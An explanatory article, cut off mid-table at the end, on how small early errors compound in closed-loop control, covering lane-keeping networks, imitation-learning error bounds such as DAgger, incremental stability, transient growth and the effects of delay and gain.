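# How small early perturbations compound into later failures in closed-loop control

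## What a feedback rollout is and how an error can grow in it

A controller is a device or program that turns observations into actions, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, or the software that steers a self-driving car. It works in a *closed loop* when its actions change the states it later observes. For example, a thermostat switches on the heating, which warms the room and changes the next temperature reading. This feedback usually makes control possible, because an error shows up in the next observation and the controller can correct it. But feedback can also carry an error forward. A small mistake or disturbance early in a run may fade, stay about the same size, or grow until a car leaves the road or a robot arm drops its load. This growth is called *compounding*, and it happens when the system's response to an error causes further error. The problem is an old one in engineering, but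 it takes a new form with neural networks because developers usually train them, and often score them, on recordings, where no feedback occurs.

### One turn of the loop

Lane keeping is about the simplest driving task that shows the feedback loop. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an NVIDIA system that keeps a car in its lane with one camera and one neural network. The network turns each picture of the road into a steering command. The car carries out the command, which slightly changes its position and angle in the lane, and the camera takes the next picture from there. At 30 frames per second, the loop repeats 1,800 times a minute. A rule that maps observations to actions, like this network, is a *policy*. One run of the policy in its environment, from start to end or failure, is a *rollout*, and the number of time steps in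 it is the *horizon*.

Before road tests, the team ran the network in a simulator built from videos of human driving. The simulator gave the network the first frame and used a model of the vehicle's dynamics to calculate where the resulting command would move the car. It then warped the next recorded frame to show the view from that position. If the network steered slightly left, the next frame showed the road from slightly further left. Once the virtual car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back, so no deviation could grow much past a metre.

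Without the warping step, the network receives each frame of the same video exactly as the human driver's camera recorded it, and the tester compares each steering command with the driver's. A command that is 1° too far left adds 1° to the measured error, but the next frame still comes from a car that a human kept in its lane. This is *open-loop* evaluation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that such tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, because the model's actions have no effect on later states. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), explains that an open-loop test scores the policy on states an expert reached, while a closed-loop test scores it on states the policy itself brings about.

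Some tests close only part of the loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, the simulator generates a new view from the car at every step, while the other vehicles replay recorded movements. If the car drifts into the next lane, its view changes accordingly, but the other vehicles don't brake for it.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested networks that predict steering angles both offline and online. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image of a sequence that the simulator had produced without the network steering. When the same network steered the simulated car, the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre, which the researchers count as leaving the lane. They attribute this to small errors accumulating over time. That is plausible by their own conversion, in which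 a steering error of 2.5° lasting 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h takes a car one metre off centre. At that rate, errors of just under 1° would have to lean the same way for roughly ten seconds to take the car 1.5 m off centre. But the offline errors were measured on images along a correctly driven path, and the network may have made larger errors once the car was off that path. The earlier errors may also have grown by themselves. The word "accumulate" covers all three possibilities, which call for different remedies.

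### Fresh errors and old ones

A one-line model separates them. Let x(t) be the car's distance from the lane centre at step t, in centimetres, and let

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + w(t).

Here w(t) is whatever new error arrives during the step: a gust, a misread shadow, a deliberately corrupted input. The number a is the *growth factor*, the ratio by which the loop multiplies the deviation that is already there. If the controller steers back a tenth of the deviation at each step, a is 0.9. If it does not respond to the deviation at all, a is 1. If it responds the wrong way and steers outward by a tenth, perhaps because an off-centre view of a straight road resembles a bend, a is 1.1. (Overcorrection can do the same damage: a controller that steers back by 2.1 times the deviation puts the car 1.1 times as far out on the other side.)

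Applying the rule n times gives

x(n) = aⁿ·x(0) + aⁿ⁻¹·w(0) + aⁿ⁻²·w(1) + … + w(n−1).

Each error is multiplied by a factor whose exponent is the number of steps that remain after the error arrives. A *perturbation* is any accidental or deliberate change to an input, state or action. It can be *one-off*, with only one non-zero term, or *persistent*, with every term non-zero. The table gives the final deviation for a push of 1 cm.

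| Growth factor a | One push, 10 steps left | One push, 50 steps left | A push at each of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 cm | 0.005 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 2.6 cm | 1.17 m | 11.6 m |

When a is 1.1, the same push causes 45 times as much final error if it comes 40 steps earlier. When a is 0.9, an early push has almost vanished by the end, and the most harmful push is one just before the end, or just before the car passes a parked lorry with little room to spare. When a is 1, timing makes no difference to the final error. The common idea that early errors are the dangerous ones therefore assumes that the growth factor exceeds 1, which a closed loop does not guarantee.

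Growth also makes the size of the push matter less than one might expect. At a = 1.1 a push of 1 cm takes 49 steps to become a metre. A push of 1 mm takes 73. Making the disturbance ten times smaller buys 24 steps, which at 30 frames per second is less than a second. (The growth factors here are for illustration, and a real car's would differ with speed, road and controller.)

The last column of the table shows the error when there is a new push at every step. At a = 0.9 the error levels off near 10 cm, where the controller removes as much in each step as the push adds. At a = 1 it reaches 50 cm, which is pure *accumulation*, the sum of fifty errors that each keep their original size. At a = 1.1 it reaches 11.6 m, of which 50 cm comes from the pushes themselves and 11.1 m from *amplification* of earlier errors. The first ten pushes account for 7.2 m of that total, and the last ten account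 for 16 cm.

How much error accumulates depends heavily on the direction of the pushes. If the fifty pushes at a = 1 go left or right at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical final error is about 7 cm. Pushes of the same size that all go the same way produce a far larger error. Both cases get the same mean absolute error, a common open-loop score for steering, because it ignores the sign of each error.

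Accumulation and amplification can both end in a late failure, and much of the evidence on learned controllers mixes them. In *ReasonBreak*, for example, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models for driving, which are neural networks that turn images and text into a planned path. They corrupted the text input at every step of a simulated drive, and justified their scoring method by saying that small early deviations can accumulate into later failures. This may well be right for their rollouts, but because the corruption never stopped, a crash near the end could also be caused mostly by the last few corrupted inputs. To find out, researchers could stop perturbing and measure whether the deviation shrinks, holds or grows, or they could perturb each rollout only once, at a different moment, and compare the endings.

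When a system has more than one number to keep track of, a disturbance can be one-off for one number and persistent for another. A car, for example, has at least a position and a heading. Suppose a single knock leaves it pointing 1° to the left, and nothing straightens it. The heading error stays at 1°, but at 30 km/h it acts as a persistent disturbance to the position, moving the car sideways by about 15 cm every second. Checking each number separately is therefore not enough to tell whether errors in such a system will decay. Control theory covers the exact conditions.

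### When the policy gets worse off-centre

In the model so far, the fresh errors do not depend on where the car is. For a learned policy, they often do. Such policies are usually trained by *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions, and expert drivers spend little time near the edge of the road. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the expert always drove near the centre, the training data contain no example of how to come back from the side, and a policy that drifts there may respond badly. This is *distribution shift*, in which the observations in use differ from those in training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the same problem for imitation in general. After one mistake, the learner may meet observations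 quite unlike the expert's, and there it makes more mistakes. *LaWanle* (2026), which examines why leading driving models fail at a simple turn, still takes this as the starting problem for cloned policies.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that a network trained only on pictures from a well-aligned car had trouble predicting the right path once the car was off-centre, so the driving system could not recover. Anticipating this, they had added pictures shifted sideways, each with a steering command back towards the centre. When they tried a network on a small wheeled robot, it followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network could correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading, so they added rotated pictures with matching corrections, and the robot then drove the path. The evidence is anecdotal,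 since it comes from one robot on one path and they do not say how many runs they made. However, the only change they describe was to widen the range of states in the training data, which one would expect to work if distribution shift was the cause.

In the one-line model, recovery examples push the growth factor a below 1. The 2016 system did this almost directly, because its training target for every shifted or rotated picture was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading within two seconds. Outside the range of those pictures, the training does not determine a.

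Suppose that a is 0.9 within 20 cm of the lane centre and 1.1 further out. (The factors are invented, but the width is plausible, since the human drivers in the NVIDIA data typically strayed from the centre with a standard deviation of about 20 cm.) A single push of 19 cm shrinks to a millimetre in 50 steps, while a single push of 21 cm carries the car past one metre in 17. If the car is instead pushed 2 cm at every step, the deviation approaches 20 cm but never reaches it. With pushes of 2.1 cm, the deviation stays within a centimetre of the first case for 28 steps, then crosses the boundary at step 29 and passes one metre at step 41. Someone who stopped both rollouts at step 28 would conclude that the controller copes with both. The failure comes late, even though the effect of each early push was shrinking, because the pushes accumulated until the car left the region where the policy works,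 and the deviation was then amplified.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes a looser version of the same idea for long drives. It describes a "snowball effect", in which deviations that are harmless over a 4-second open-loop test cascade over routes lasting several minutes. In one of its examples, a small delay makes the car miss a green light, which changes the situation it faces next. A single growth factor describes this poorly, because the error is not simply a growing distance from a lane centre. The paper presents the effect as a candidate mechanism, so the effect needs separate evidence.

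### Measuring the deviation

Driving papers often use two distances to measure error. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between a predicted path and a reference path over the horizon. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance between the two paths at the last step. Both can also be computed for a path the car has actually driven. For the single 1 cm push at a = 1.1, the final error after 50 steps is 1.17 m but the average is only 26 cm, so an average can understate a late failure.

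Neither distance measures how much of the error a perturbation caused, because simulated cars wander even without one. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore use *excess deviation*, the deviation under perturbation minus the deviation of the matching unperturbed rollout. *Attack success rate* is the share of rollouts that meet a success condition, which has to be stated because it varies so much. It can be a collision or a road departure, which are *system-level failures*, or an excess deviation that stays above a threshold for several steps. Under the second condition, an attack can count as a success while the car is still in its lane.

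## What control theory says about growth and decay

Excess deviation compares a perturbed rollout with an unperturbed one. Control theory starts from the same comparison. A system has *incremental stability* if two trajectories that start or run slightly differently converge again. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use one of the strictest versions, *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. A system has this property if there are two fixed numbers, C (at least 1) and ρ (between 0 and 1), such that for any two starting states and any two sequences of inputs

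‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρᵗ·‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + C·[ρᵗ⁻¹·‖u(0) − u′(0)‖ + ρᵗ⁻²·‖u(1) − u′(1)‖ + … + ‖u(t−1) − u′(t−1)‖].

Here x(t) and x′(t) are the states of the two runs at step t, u and u′ are their inputs, and the double bars stand for the size of a difference. For a car with a controller, the state includes position and heading, and u is whatever a disturbance adds to the controller's command.

The term C·ρᵗ·‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ bounds how much of an initial difference can remain after t steps. With ρ = 0.9, this bound halves about every seven steps. The sum in square brackets bounds the effect of input differences, each of which fades after it arrives, as the pushes did in the one-line model at a = 0.9. The constant C allows for temporary growth. With C = 1, an initial difference must shrink from the first step, while C = 4 lets it grow severalfold first, as long as it stays within 4·ρᵗ times its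 starting size. The one-line model at a = 0.9 satisfies the inequality with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

Now suppose that both runs start in the same state, and that a persistent perturbation changes the input by at most ε at every step. The starting difference is zero, which leaves

deviation at step t ≤ C·ε·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹) = C·ε·(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) < C·ε/(1 − ρ).

However long the perturbation lasts, the deviation stays below C/(1 − ρ) times the perturbation's size. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the factor is 10, which is why the one-line model levelled off at 10 cm under pushes of 1 cm. For ρ = 0.99 it is 100, so a car can still drift a long way under a stable loop that corrects slowly. The bound is a worst case, since errors that change direction partly cancel.

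Simchowitz and colleagues use the same factor to bound how much worse an imperfect imitator performs than the expert. If the loop formed by the learned policy and its environment satisfies the inequality, the gap is at most C/(1 − ρ) · (2 + L) times the policy's summed action errors on the expert's states, where L is the steepest rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. The errors therefore add up without compounding. However, the result assumes that the loop is stable, and low error on the expert's states does not establish that.

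### Why the comparison is between two runs

Under older definitions, a system is stable if it returns to one fixed point, such as a set temperature. A policy that imitates an expert usually has to follow a path, so *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies this condition to the difference between trajectories.

A system can settle at a point and still fail this condition, as Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, show with a simple example. The state is a point on a plane. At each step it moves slightly closer to the origin and also turns around it, anticlockwise in the right half of the plane and clockwise in the left half. Every run ends at the origin. But consider two runs that start a metre below the origin, one 1 mm to the right of the vertical axis and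 the other 1 mm to the left. If each step turns the point by 10° and brings it 1% closer, the two runs are on opposite sides of the origin after nine steps, 1.8 m apart. (The numbers are for illustration.)

Incremental stability is sufficient to keep small errors small, but a control loop can work without it. For example, two cars that pass a parked lorry on different sides diverge, yet both may arrive safely. A large measured distance between two paths therefore does not by itself show that either is dangerous.

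### Growth around one trajectory

The inequality has to hold for every pair of runs, which is a lot to ask of a car or a robot arm. It is easier to ask how a very small deviation d(t) develops around the path that the system is on. To a good approximation,

d(t+1) = (A + B·K)·d(t).

The matrix A describes how the next state changes with the present state if the action stays the same. B describes how the next state changes with the action, and K describes how the controller's action changes with the state. In classical lane keeping, an engineer chooses K to make the loop stable. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) does this for a model that includes lateral offset and heading error (with the opposite sign convention, A − BK). With a neural network, K is the slope of the network at a given state, which nobody chose directly. Two networks can give the same steering command in the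 centre of the lane, and so get the same open-loop score there, but have different slopes and therefore different growth factors.

All three matrices vary along the path, so the deviation after many steps depends on their combined effect. The *largest Lyapunov exponent* λ averages this effect over a long run. It is the limit, as t grows, of

(1/t)·ln(‖d(t)‖/‖d(0)‖)

for a vanishingly small initial deviation in the direction that grows fastest. In the one-line model λ is simply ln a, which is −0.105 for a = 0.9 and 0.095 for a = 1.1. If the growth factor is 1.5 on bends and 0.6 on straights, and a road has equal numbers of steps on each, the product over one pair is 0.9, so λ is negative and errors fade in the long run. But five steps in a row on a bend still multiply an error by 7.6. A long-run average can hide the place where a car is most likely to leave the road.

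Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for controllers that had learned simulated tasks by trial and error. Two of the three learning algorithms they tested produced negative exponents in the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. All three produced positive exponents in the four walking and running tasks. With no controller, the exponent was zero in every task, so the growth came from the controllers. In one walking example, changing the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005° led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

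These controllers still earned high rewards on average. A positive exponent means that small differences grow, but the walker may keep walking with its steps in a different order. Young and Pugeault found that some perturbations could still greatly reduce the total reward, which an average over runs does not show. *Chaos*, in which nearby paths separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region, gives a positive exponent, but *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) points out that an unstable equilibrium can have one too, as the one-line model does at a = 1.1.

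*GIFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for stability cut the exponent by roughly a factor of ten for two common learning algorithms. Where the exponent remains positive, a small deviation still doubles, but it takes about ten times as many steps.

### Where exponential growth ends

At a = 1.1, a 1 cm error in the one-line model grows to 1,900 km after 200 steps, which take under seven seconds at 30 frames per second. A car's deviation can't grow this large, because the equation for d(t) holds only while the deviation is small. Eventually the steering reaches its stop, the tyres lose grip, or the car leaves the road or hits something.

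A deviation can also stop growing much without a crash. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, changed a single action in simulated robot-arm tasks by about the size of a typical policy error, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. The arm usually moved away from its original path quickly for a few steps, then the gap stopped widening much. In demonstrations of a lifting task, Goyal classed 70% of states as unstable when fitting the growth rate over 8 steps, but only 21% over 24. A state counted as unstable if the fitted rate would at least double the deviation over the window and its sign was statistically clear. A growth rate therefore means little without its measurement period, and extending an early rate to a whole rollout can exaggerate the danger. The result comes from one author's simulations, though the same shift appeared in all twelve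 tasks.

Recovery can also become impossible when an actuator reaches its limit. Suppose that without control, a system multiplies a deviation by 1.2 at each step, and that the controller subtracts 0.3 times the deviation, giving a growth factor of 0.9. If the actuator can subtract at most 1 unit per step, the controller can bring a deviation of 4.9 units back toward zero, but a deviation of 5.1 grows whatever the controller does, because the system adds more than 1 unit per step.

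Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026) met such a limit in *Drifting in the Future*, where they automated a Mercedes sports car to drift, or hold a controlled slide. The car could reliably hold an angle of about 34° between the direction it pointed and the direction it moved. Above about 37°, the controller regularly commanded more steering than the wheels could turn, and the car spun.

### Stable systems that grow first

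A system in which every error eventually vanishes can still amplify an error for a while. Take two quantities x and y that change at each step according to

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + y(t)

y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t).

The matrix has the rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues, the growth factors that determine its long-run behaviour, are 0.9, and its Lyapunov exponent is negative. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, x shrinks by a tenth per step. But if x starts at 0 and y at 1, x is k·0.9ᵏ⁻¹ after k steps, because each step adds y to x while both decay. It reaches 3.3 after five steps, peaks at about 3.9 after nine and ten, and doesn't fall below 1 until step 35.

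If the system fails whenever x exceeds 3, this push causes a failure at step 5, even though x would otherwise have returned to zero. The direction of the push also matters. A tester who only pushes x would conclude that the system starts reducing every error immediately.

Polyak, Shcherbakov and Smirnov (2018), in *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations*, derive the formula for this peak and extend it to longer chains. With two quantities and a decay factor ρ close to 1, the peak is about 1/(e·(1 − ρ)), so at ρ = 0.99 a unit push grows to about 37. If a third quantity feeds y in the same way, the peak at ρ = 0.9 rises from 3.9 to 28. With seven quantities and a decay factor of 6/7, it exceeds 20,000. These chains are extreme cases, but even a chain of two can produce a large deviation if the perturbation persists. Polyak and colleagues show that n quantities with equal decay factors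 turn a constant disturbance ε into a deviation of up to ε/(1 − ρ)ⁿ. For the pair with ρ = 0.9, pushing y by 1 mm at every step eventually moves x by 10 cm, while pushing x directly by the same amount moves it by only 1 cm.

The constant C in the stability inequality accounts for this growth. For this matrix, C must be about 7.6 when ρ = 0.95. No finite C works for ρ = 0.9, because the extra factor k eventually outgrows any constant. A decay rate quoted without C is therefore of little use for judging safety.

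*Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) points out that stable eigenvalues do not determine how a system behaves over a finite time. Mathematicians use another number, the Kreiss constant, to estimate how much a perturbation can grow before it decays. According to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019), this constant equals 1 for stable normal matrices, whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, and can be arbitrarily large for other stable matrices.

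In a real loop, the temporary rise can become permanent. Polyak and colleagues warn that the peak may carry a system out of the region where the linear equations hold and from which it would return, and *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* (2019) describes how a system with well-damped eigenvalues can become unstable in this way. Suppose that region extends to x = 20 cm. After a 5 cm push in y, x peaks at 19 cm and then decays, but after a 6 cm push it peaks at 23 cm and may not come back. Tuning a controller for the fastest possible eventual decay can make this worse because it also tends to raise the peaks, according to *Estimates of Amplitudes of Transient Regimes in Quasi-Controllable Discrete Systems* (2009).

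### A car with a small heading error

A car has a similar chain, because its heading determines how fast its lateral position changes. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight road, pointing 0.5° to the left, with no correction. It moves sideways at 25·sin(0.5°) = 0.22 m/s, so after 4 s it is 0.87 m off centre. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so by then its tyres are on the line.

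A constant error in curvature adds another link to the chain. The car now follows a slight bend that the road doesn't have, so its heading error grows steadily and its offset grows with the square of time:

offset = ½·v²·Δκ·t².

Here v is the speed and Δκ is the curvature error, which is 1 divided by the radius of the unwanted bend. For a radius of 10 km, the offset is 0.5 m after 4 s and 2 m after 8 s. In a car with 2.7 m between the axles, an error of about a sixtieth of a degree at the front wheels produces this bend. In both cases the offset grows because nothing responds to it, so neither is compounding as defined here. The growth is proportional to time or to time squared, which in the long run is much slower than exponential growth.

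Now add a steering correction. For each metre off centre, let the controller steer so that the car accelerates back towards the centre at 1 m/s². For each metre per second of sideways speed, which is proportional to the heading error, let it add 1.4 m/s² against the movement. With e for the offset, e′ for the sideways speed and e″ for the sideways acceleration, this gives

e″ = −e − 1.4·e′,

the equation of a weight on a spring with a damper. (It ignores tyre slip and the time the car takes to turn.) The same heading error of 0.5° now takes the car 10 cm off centre after 1.1 s, and at 4 s the offset is 5 mm instead of 87 cm. The constant curvature error produces a steady offset of 6 cm instead of one that keeps growing.

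If the correction acts without delay, this simple loop is stable for any positive strengths of the two terms. More detailed models have tighter stability limits, which *The effects of four-wheel steering on the path-tracking control of automated vehicles* (2024) derives for a car that also steers with its rear wheels.

### Delay and gain

Every real correction is delayed, because cameras, computers, actuators and people all take time to respond. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) models a human driver with a delay of 0.2 s. The strength of a correction is its *gain*. A higher gain reduces the steady error, but it also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. The table gives the steady error and the tolerable delay for the car above.

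| Gain on both corrections | Steady offset from the curvature error | Delay above which oscillations grow |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.3 cm | 0.74 s |
| Doubled | 3.1 cm | 0.46 s |
| Quadrupled | 1.6 cm | 0.26 s |

With a delay of 0.3 s, the original controller still works well, and the offset shrinks by more than half each second. The controller with four times the gain now fails. The car swings from side to side with a period of about 1.2 s, and each swing is about 1.7 times as wide as the last. A 5 cm swing grows to a metre in a little over 7 s. Nothing disturbs the car during this time, so the growth comes entirely from the loop's response to its own earlier error.

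This happens because of timing. As *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (2025) explains, a delay leaves the size of an oscillating signal unchanged but shifts it within its cycle, and the shift is larger for faster oscillations. A higher gain makes the car swing faster, so 0.3 s goes from about a twentieth of a cycle to about a quarter. The part of the correction that should resist the sideways movement then arrives when the car is already moving back, and pushes it further in that direction. (In a line of cars, late reactions can also amplify a disturbance from one car to the next.)

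Engineers guard against this with two margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* is the extra shift the loop could tolerate. *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation* (2018) describes the phase margin as room for time delays. In the example, the phase margin is 65° of a cycle at the original gain, which corresponds to the 0.74 s in the table. A controller that acts in discrete steps has a built-in delay because it holds each command until the next step. That delay is why the one-line model became unstable when the controller steered back by 2.1 times the deviation.

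A drifting car has much less room for delay, since it is already unstable without control. On the Mercedes, the steering lagged its commands by about 140 ms and the engine by about 280 ms. In an idealised simulation, Werner and colleagues found that adding delay alone made the slide angle oscillate, and that the oscillations became catastrophic above 95 ms. On the real car, they grew until the car spun. The team then gave the controller a prediction of the car's state 170 ms ahead, so that its commands would suit the car's state when they took effect. The growing oscillations disappeared in simulation and on the track, and with some further changes the car drifted through a figure of eight within 1.1 m of its path. This is good evidence that delay caused the oscillations, although the team tested only circles and figures of eight and has no formal proof of stability.

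A delayed loop can also fail before any oscillation builds up. In *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated Toyota Prius without delay compensation overshot its first turn and hit an obstacle on the way back to its path. A better controller cannot always fix this. In the lane-keeping example in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020), a controller with a delay and no advance knowledge of the road's curvature could not guarantee, from any starting state, that the car would stay within its limits.

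### Feedback and the particular loop

Feedback is meant to remove errors, and it usually does. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that keeping a system near a target often requires feedback. Whether errors compound depends on the particular loop and its state. For example, feedback control of the same car at the same speed can remove an error or amplify it, depending on the gain and the delay.

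Feedback can also stop an error from growing without removing it. Goyal repeated the robot-arm measurements with the policy choosing a new action at every step. For these policies, errors that had clearly grown during blind replay often no longer did so, but they rarely clearly shrank.

Whether a controller is stabilising also depends on the system it controls. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems, each stable both alone and with its own controller, and show that swapping the controllers makes both unstable. A learned policy can destabilise a stable system in the same way if its training data do not distinguish between the two systems.

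## Why learned controllers are prone to compounding

Behaviour cloning doesn't determine how a policy responds to deviations missing from its recordings. The possible damage depends on the kind of action the policy produces. If it picks from a short list, such as the buttons of a game controller, the performance lost to its mistakes grows at most with the square of the horizon, and sometimes far more slowly. The error can grow exponentially when the policy outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, even in a system that would settle down on its own.

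### One mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon. Their bound is in terms of mistakes rather than metres, so let e now be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. A rollout has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1.

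Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most e. In the worst case the policy never recovers and pays the full cost at every remaining step. A mistake at the first step then costs H, a mistake at the second costs H − 1, and so on, which gives an expected extra cost of at most

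e·H + e·(H − 1) + … + e·1 = e·H·(H + 1)/2.

If the mistakes cluster in the early steps, the total can approach e·H², the usual form of the bound. If they are spread evenly, the sum for e = 0.001 is about 5 lost steps at H = 100 and 500 at H = 1,000. The exact averages for a policy that never recovers are lower, at 4.9 and 368, because a rollout can have only one first mistake. A policy that recovers at once would lose 0.1 steps and 1 step on average, respectively.

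The bound is tight, meaning that some problems do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. One mistake can carry forward until another reverses it. At e = 0.001, the program makes 4.7 mistakes on average in 100 outputs, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry forward.

A mistake can ruin the rest of a rollout even if the deviation does not grow. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning algorithm, which always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program often walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck, because no recording showed how to get unstuck. More recordings of the algorithm did not help.

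### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound without the square. Here e is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. If one wrong action costs at most u more than the right one when the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's extra cost is at most u·e·H.

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. A rollout in which the policy acts for 10 steps and the expert finishes differs from one in which the policy acts for 11 only in who chooses the eleventh action. The policy's choice differs from the expert's with probability e on average, and when it does, it adds at most u to the total cost. Adding up H such differences gives the extra cost of using the policy instead of the expert for the whole rollout. With u = 5, e = 0.001 and H = 1,000, that extra cost is at most 5. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be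 as large as H, and the bound is e·H² again.

To get a low error rate in the states it reaches, a policy has to train on them. Ross and colleagues propose a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert acts and a policy learns from the recordings. In each later round, the current policy acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in every state the policy reached, and a new policy learns from all the data so far. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

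After DAgger has run for a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon, at least one of its policies has an error rate, in the states it visits, close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve on all the collected data. The proof assumes a well-behaved loss function and enough data in each round. DAgger doesn't help if no available policy can imitate the expert in those states.

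Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a floating track, where a large enough error sends the kart over the edge. A simple linear controller learned to steer from a human's driving, using images of 25 by 19 pixels. The cloned policy did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. This is only one track in one game, but it supports the explanation, because extra data helped only when they came from states the learner had reached.

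### When a longer horizon need not hurt

DAgger needs an expert on call, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a common version of behaviour cloning can do as well from recordings alone, under certain conditions. This version uses the *logarithmic loss*, which means it chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable.

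The improvement comes from counting spoiled rollouts instead of single mistakes. Suppose that rollouts last 1,000 steps and that a policy makes mistakes in 0.1% of the expert's states. At that rate, it might make one mistake in every rollout, or a thousand mistakes in one rollout out of a thousand and none in the others. If mistakes are irreversible, every rollout is spoiled in the first case, but only one in a thousand is spoiled in the second.

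Foster and colleagues therefore bound the share of rollouts that contain any mistake at all. Since the policy and the expert do the same thing until they first disagree, this share is the same in the policy's own rollouts as in the expert's. With n recordings and N candidate policies, the extra cost is then at most

8·R·ln(2N/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ, where R is the most that a whole rollout can gain or lose. The horizon does not appear. For a million candidates and 95% confidence, 14,000 recordings bring the bound down to 1% of R, whether each recording lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but not to its square.

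The result requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies. If even the best candidate errs at some fixed rate per step, the extra cost of a policy trained only to minimise mismatches can reach the order of that rate times R·H, which is again quadratic in the horizon when R = H. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and describes quadratically compounding errors as the main limitation of offline methods such as behaviour cloning. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks in this field nearly always do, because otherwise ln N grows with the horizon. Finally, the expert must always take the same action in the same state. If it acts partly at random and every step counts towards the cost, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

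Under these conditions, no interactive method improves on the bound for every problem. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help on some problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is hard to copy, but its consequences are easy to correct one step later.

They tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, and they rescaled rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. The walker's shortfall did not depend on run length, and the game player's shrank slightly as runs got longer. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall did grow, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. The walker's actions are continuous, so its result is worth weighing against the theorems that follow.

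### Why continuous actions are different

A bound that counts mistakes is useful only if the policy can avoid them. A network can learn to press the same button as the expert, but if the expert steers by 2.31°, the network will output 2.30° or 2.314°. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this problem remains even when a policy learns a simple function of one variable from n exact samples. Its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but in the worst case its probability of an exact match stays at zero. The error rate e is then 1, and the bound e·H² exceeds the largest loss a rollout can have. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest 0.1° would make exact matches possible but leave an error of up to 0.05° at every step, which the loop can amplify.

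The loop can amplify errors exponentially even when the system is incrementally stable both on its own and with its expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show this by constructing two systems that each meet these conditions but are not incrementally stable with the other's expert.

The state in their core example has two numbers, x and y, and the policy's action adds u to x and v to y. With the free parameter set to 0.2, the two candidate systems and their experts are as follows.

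| | Next x | Next y | Expert's u | Expert's v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.3x |
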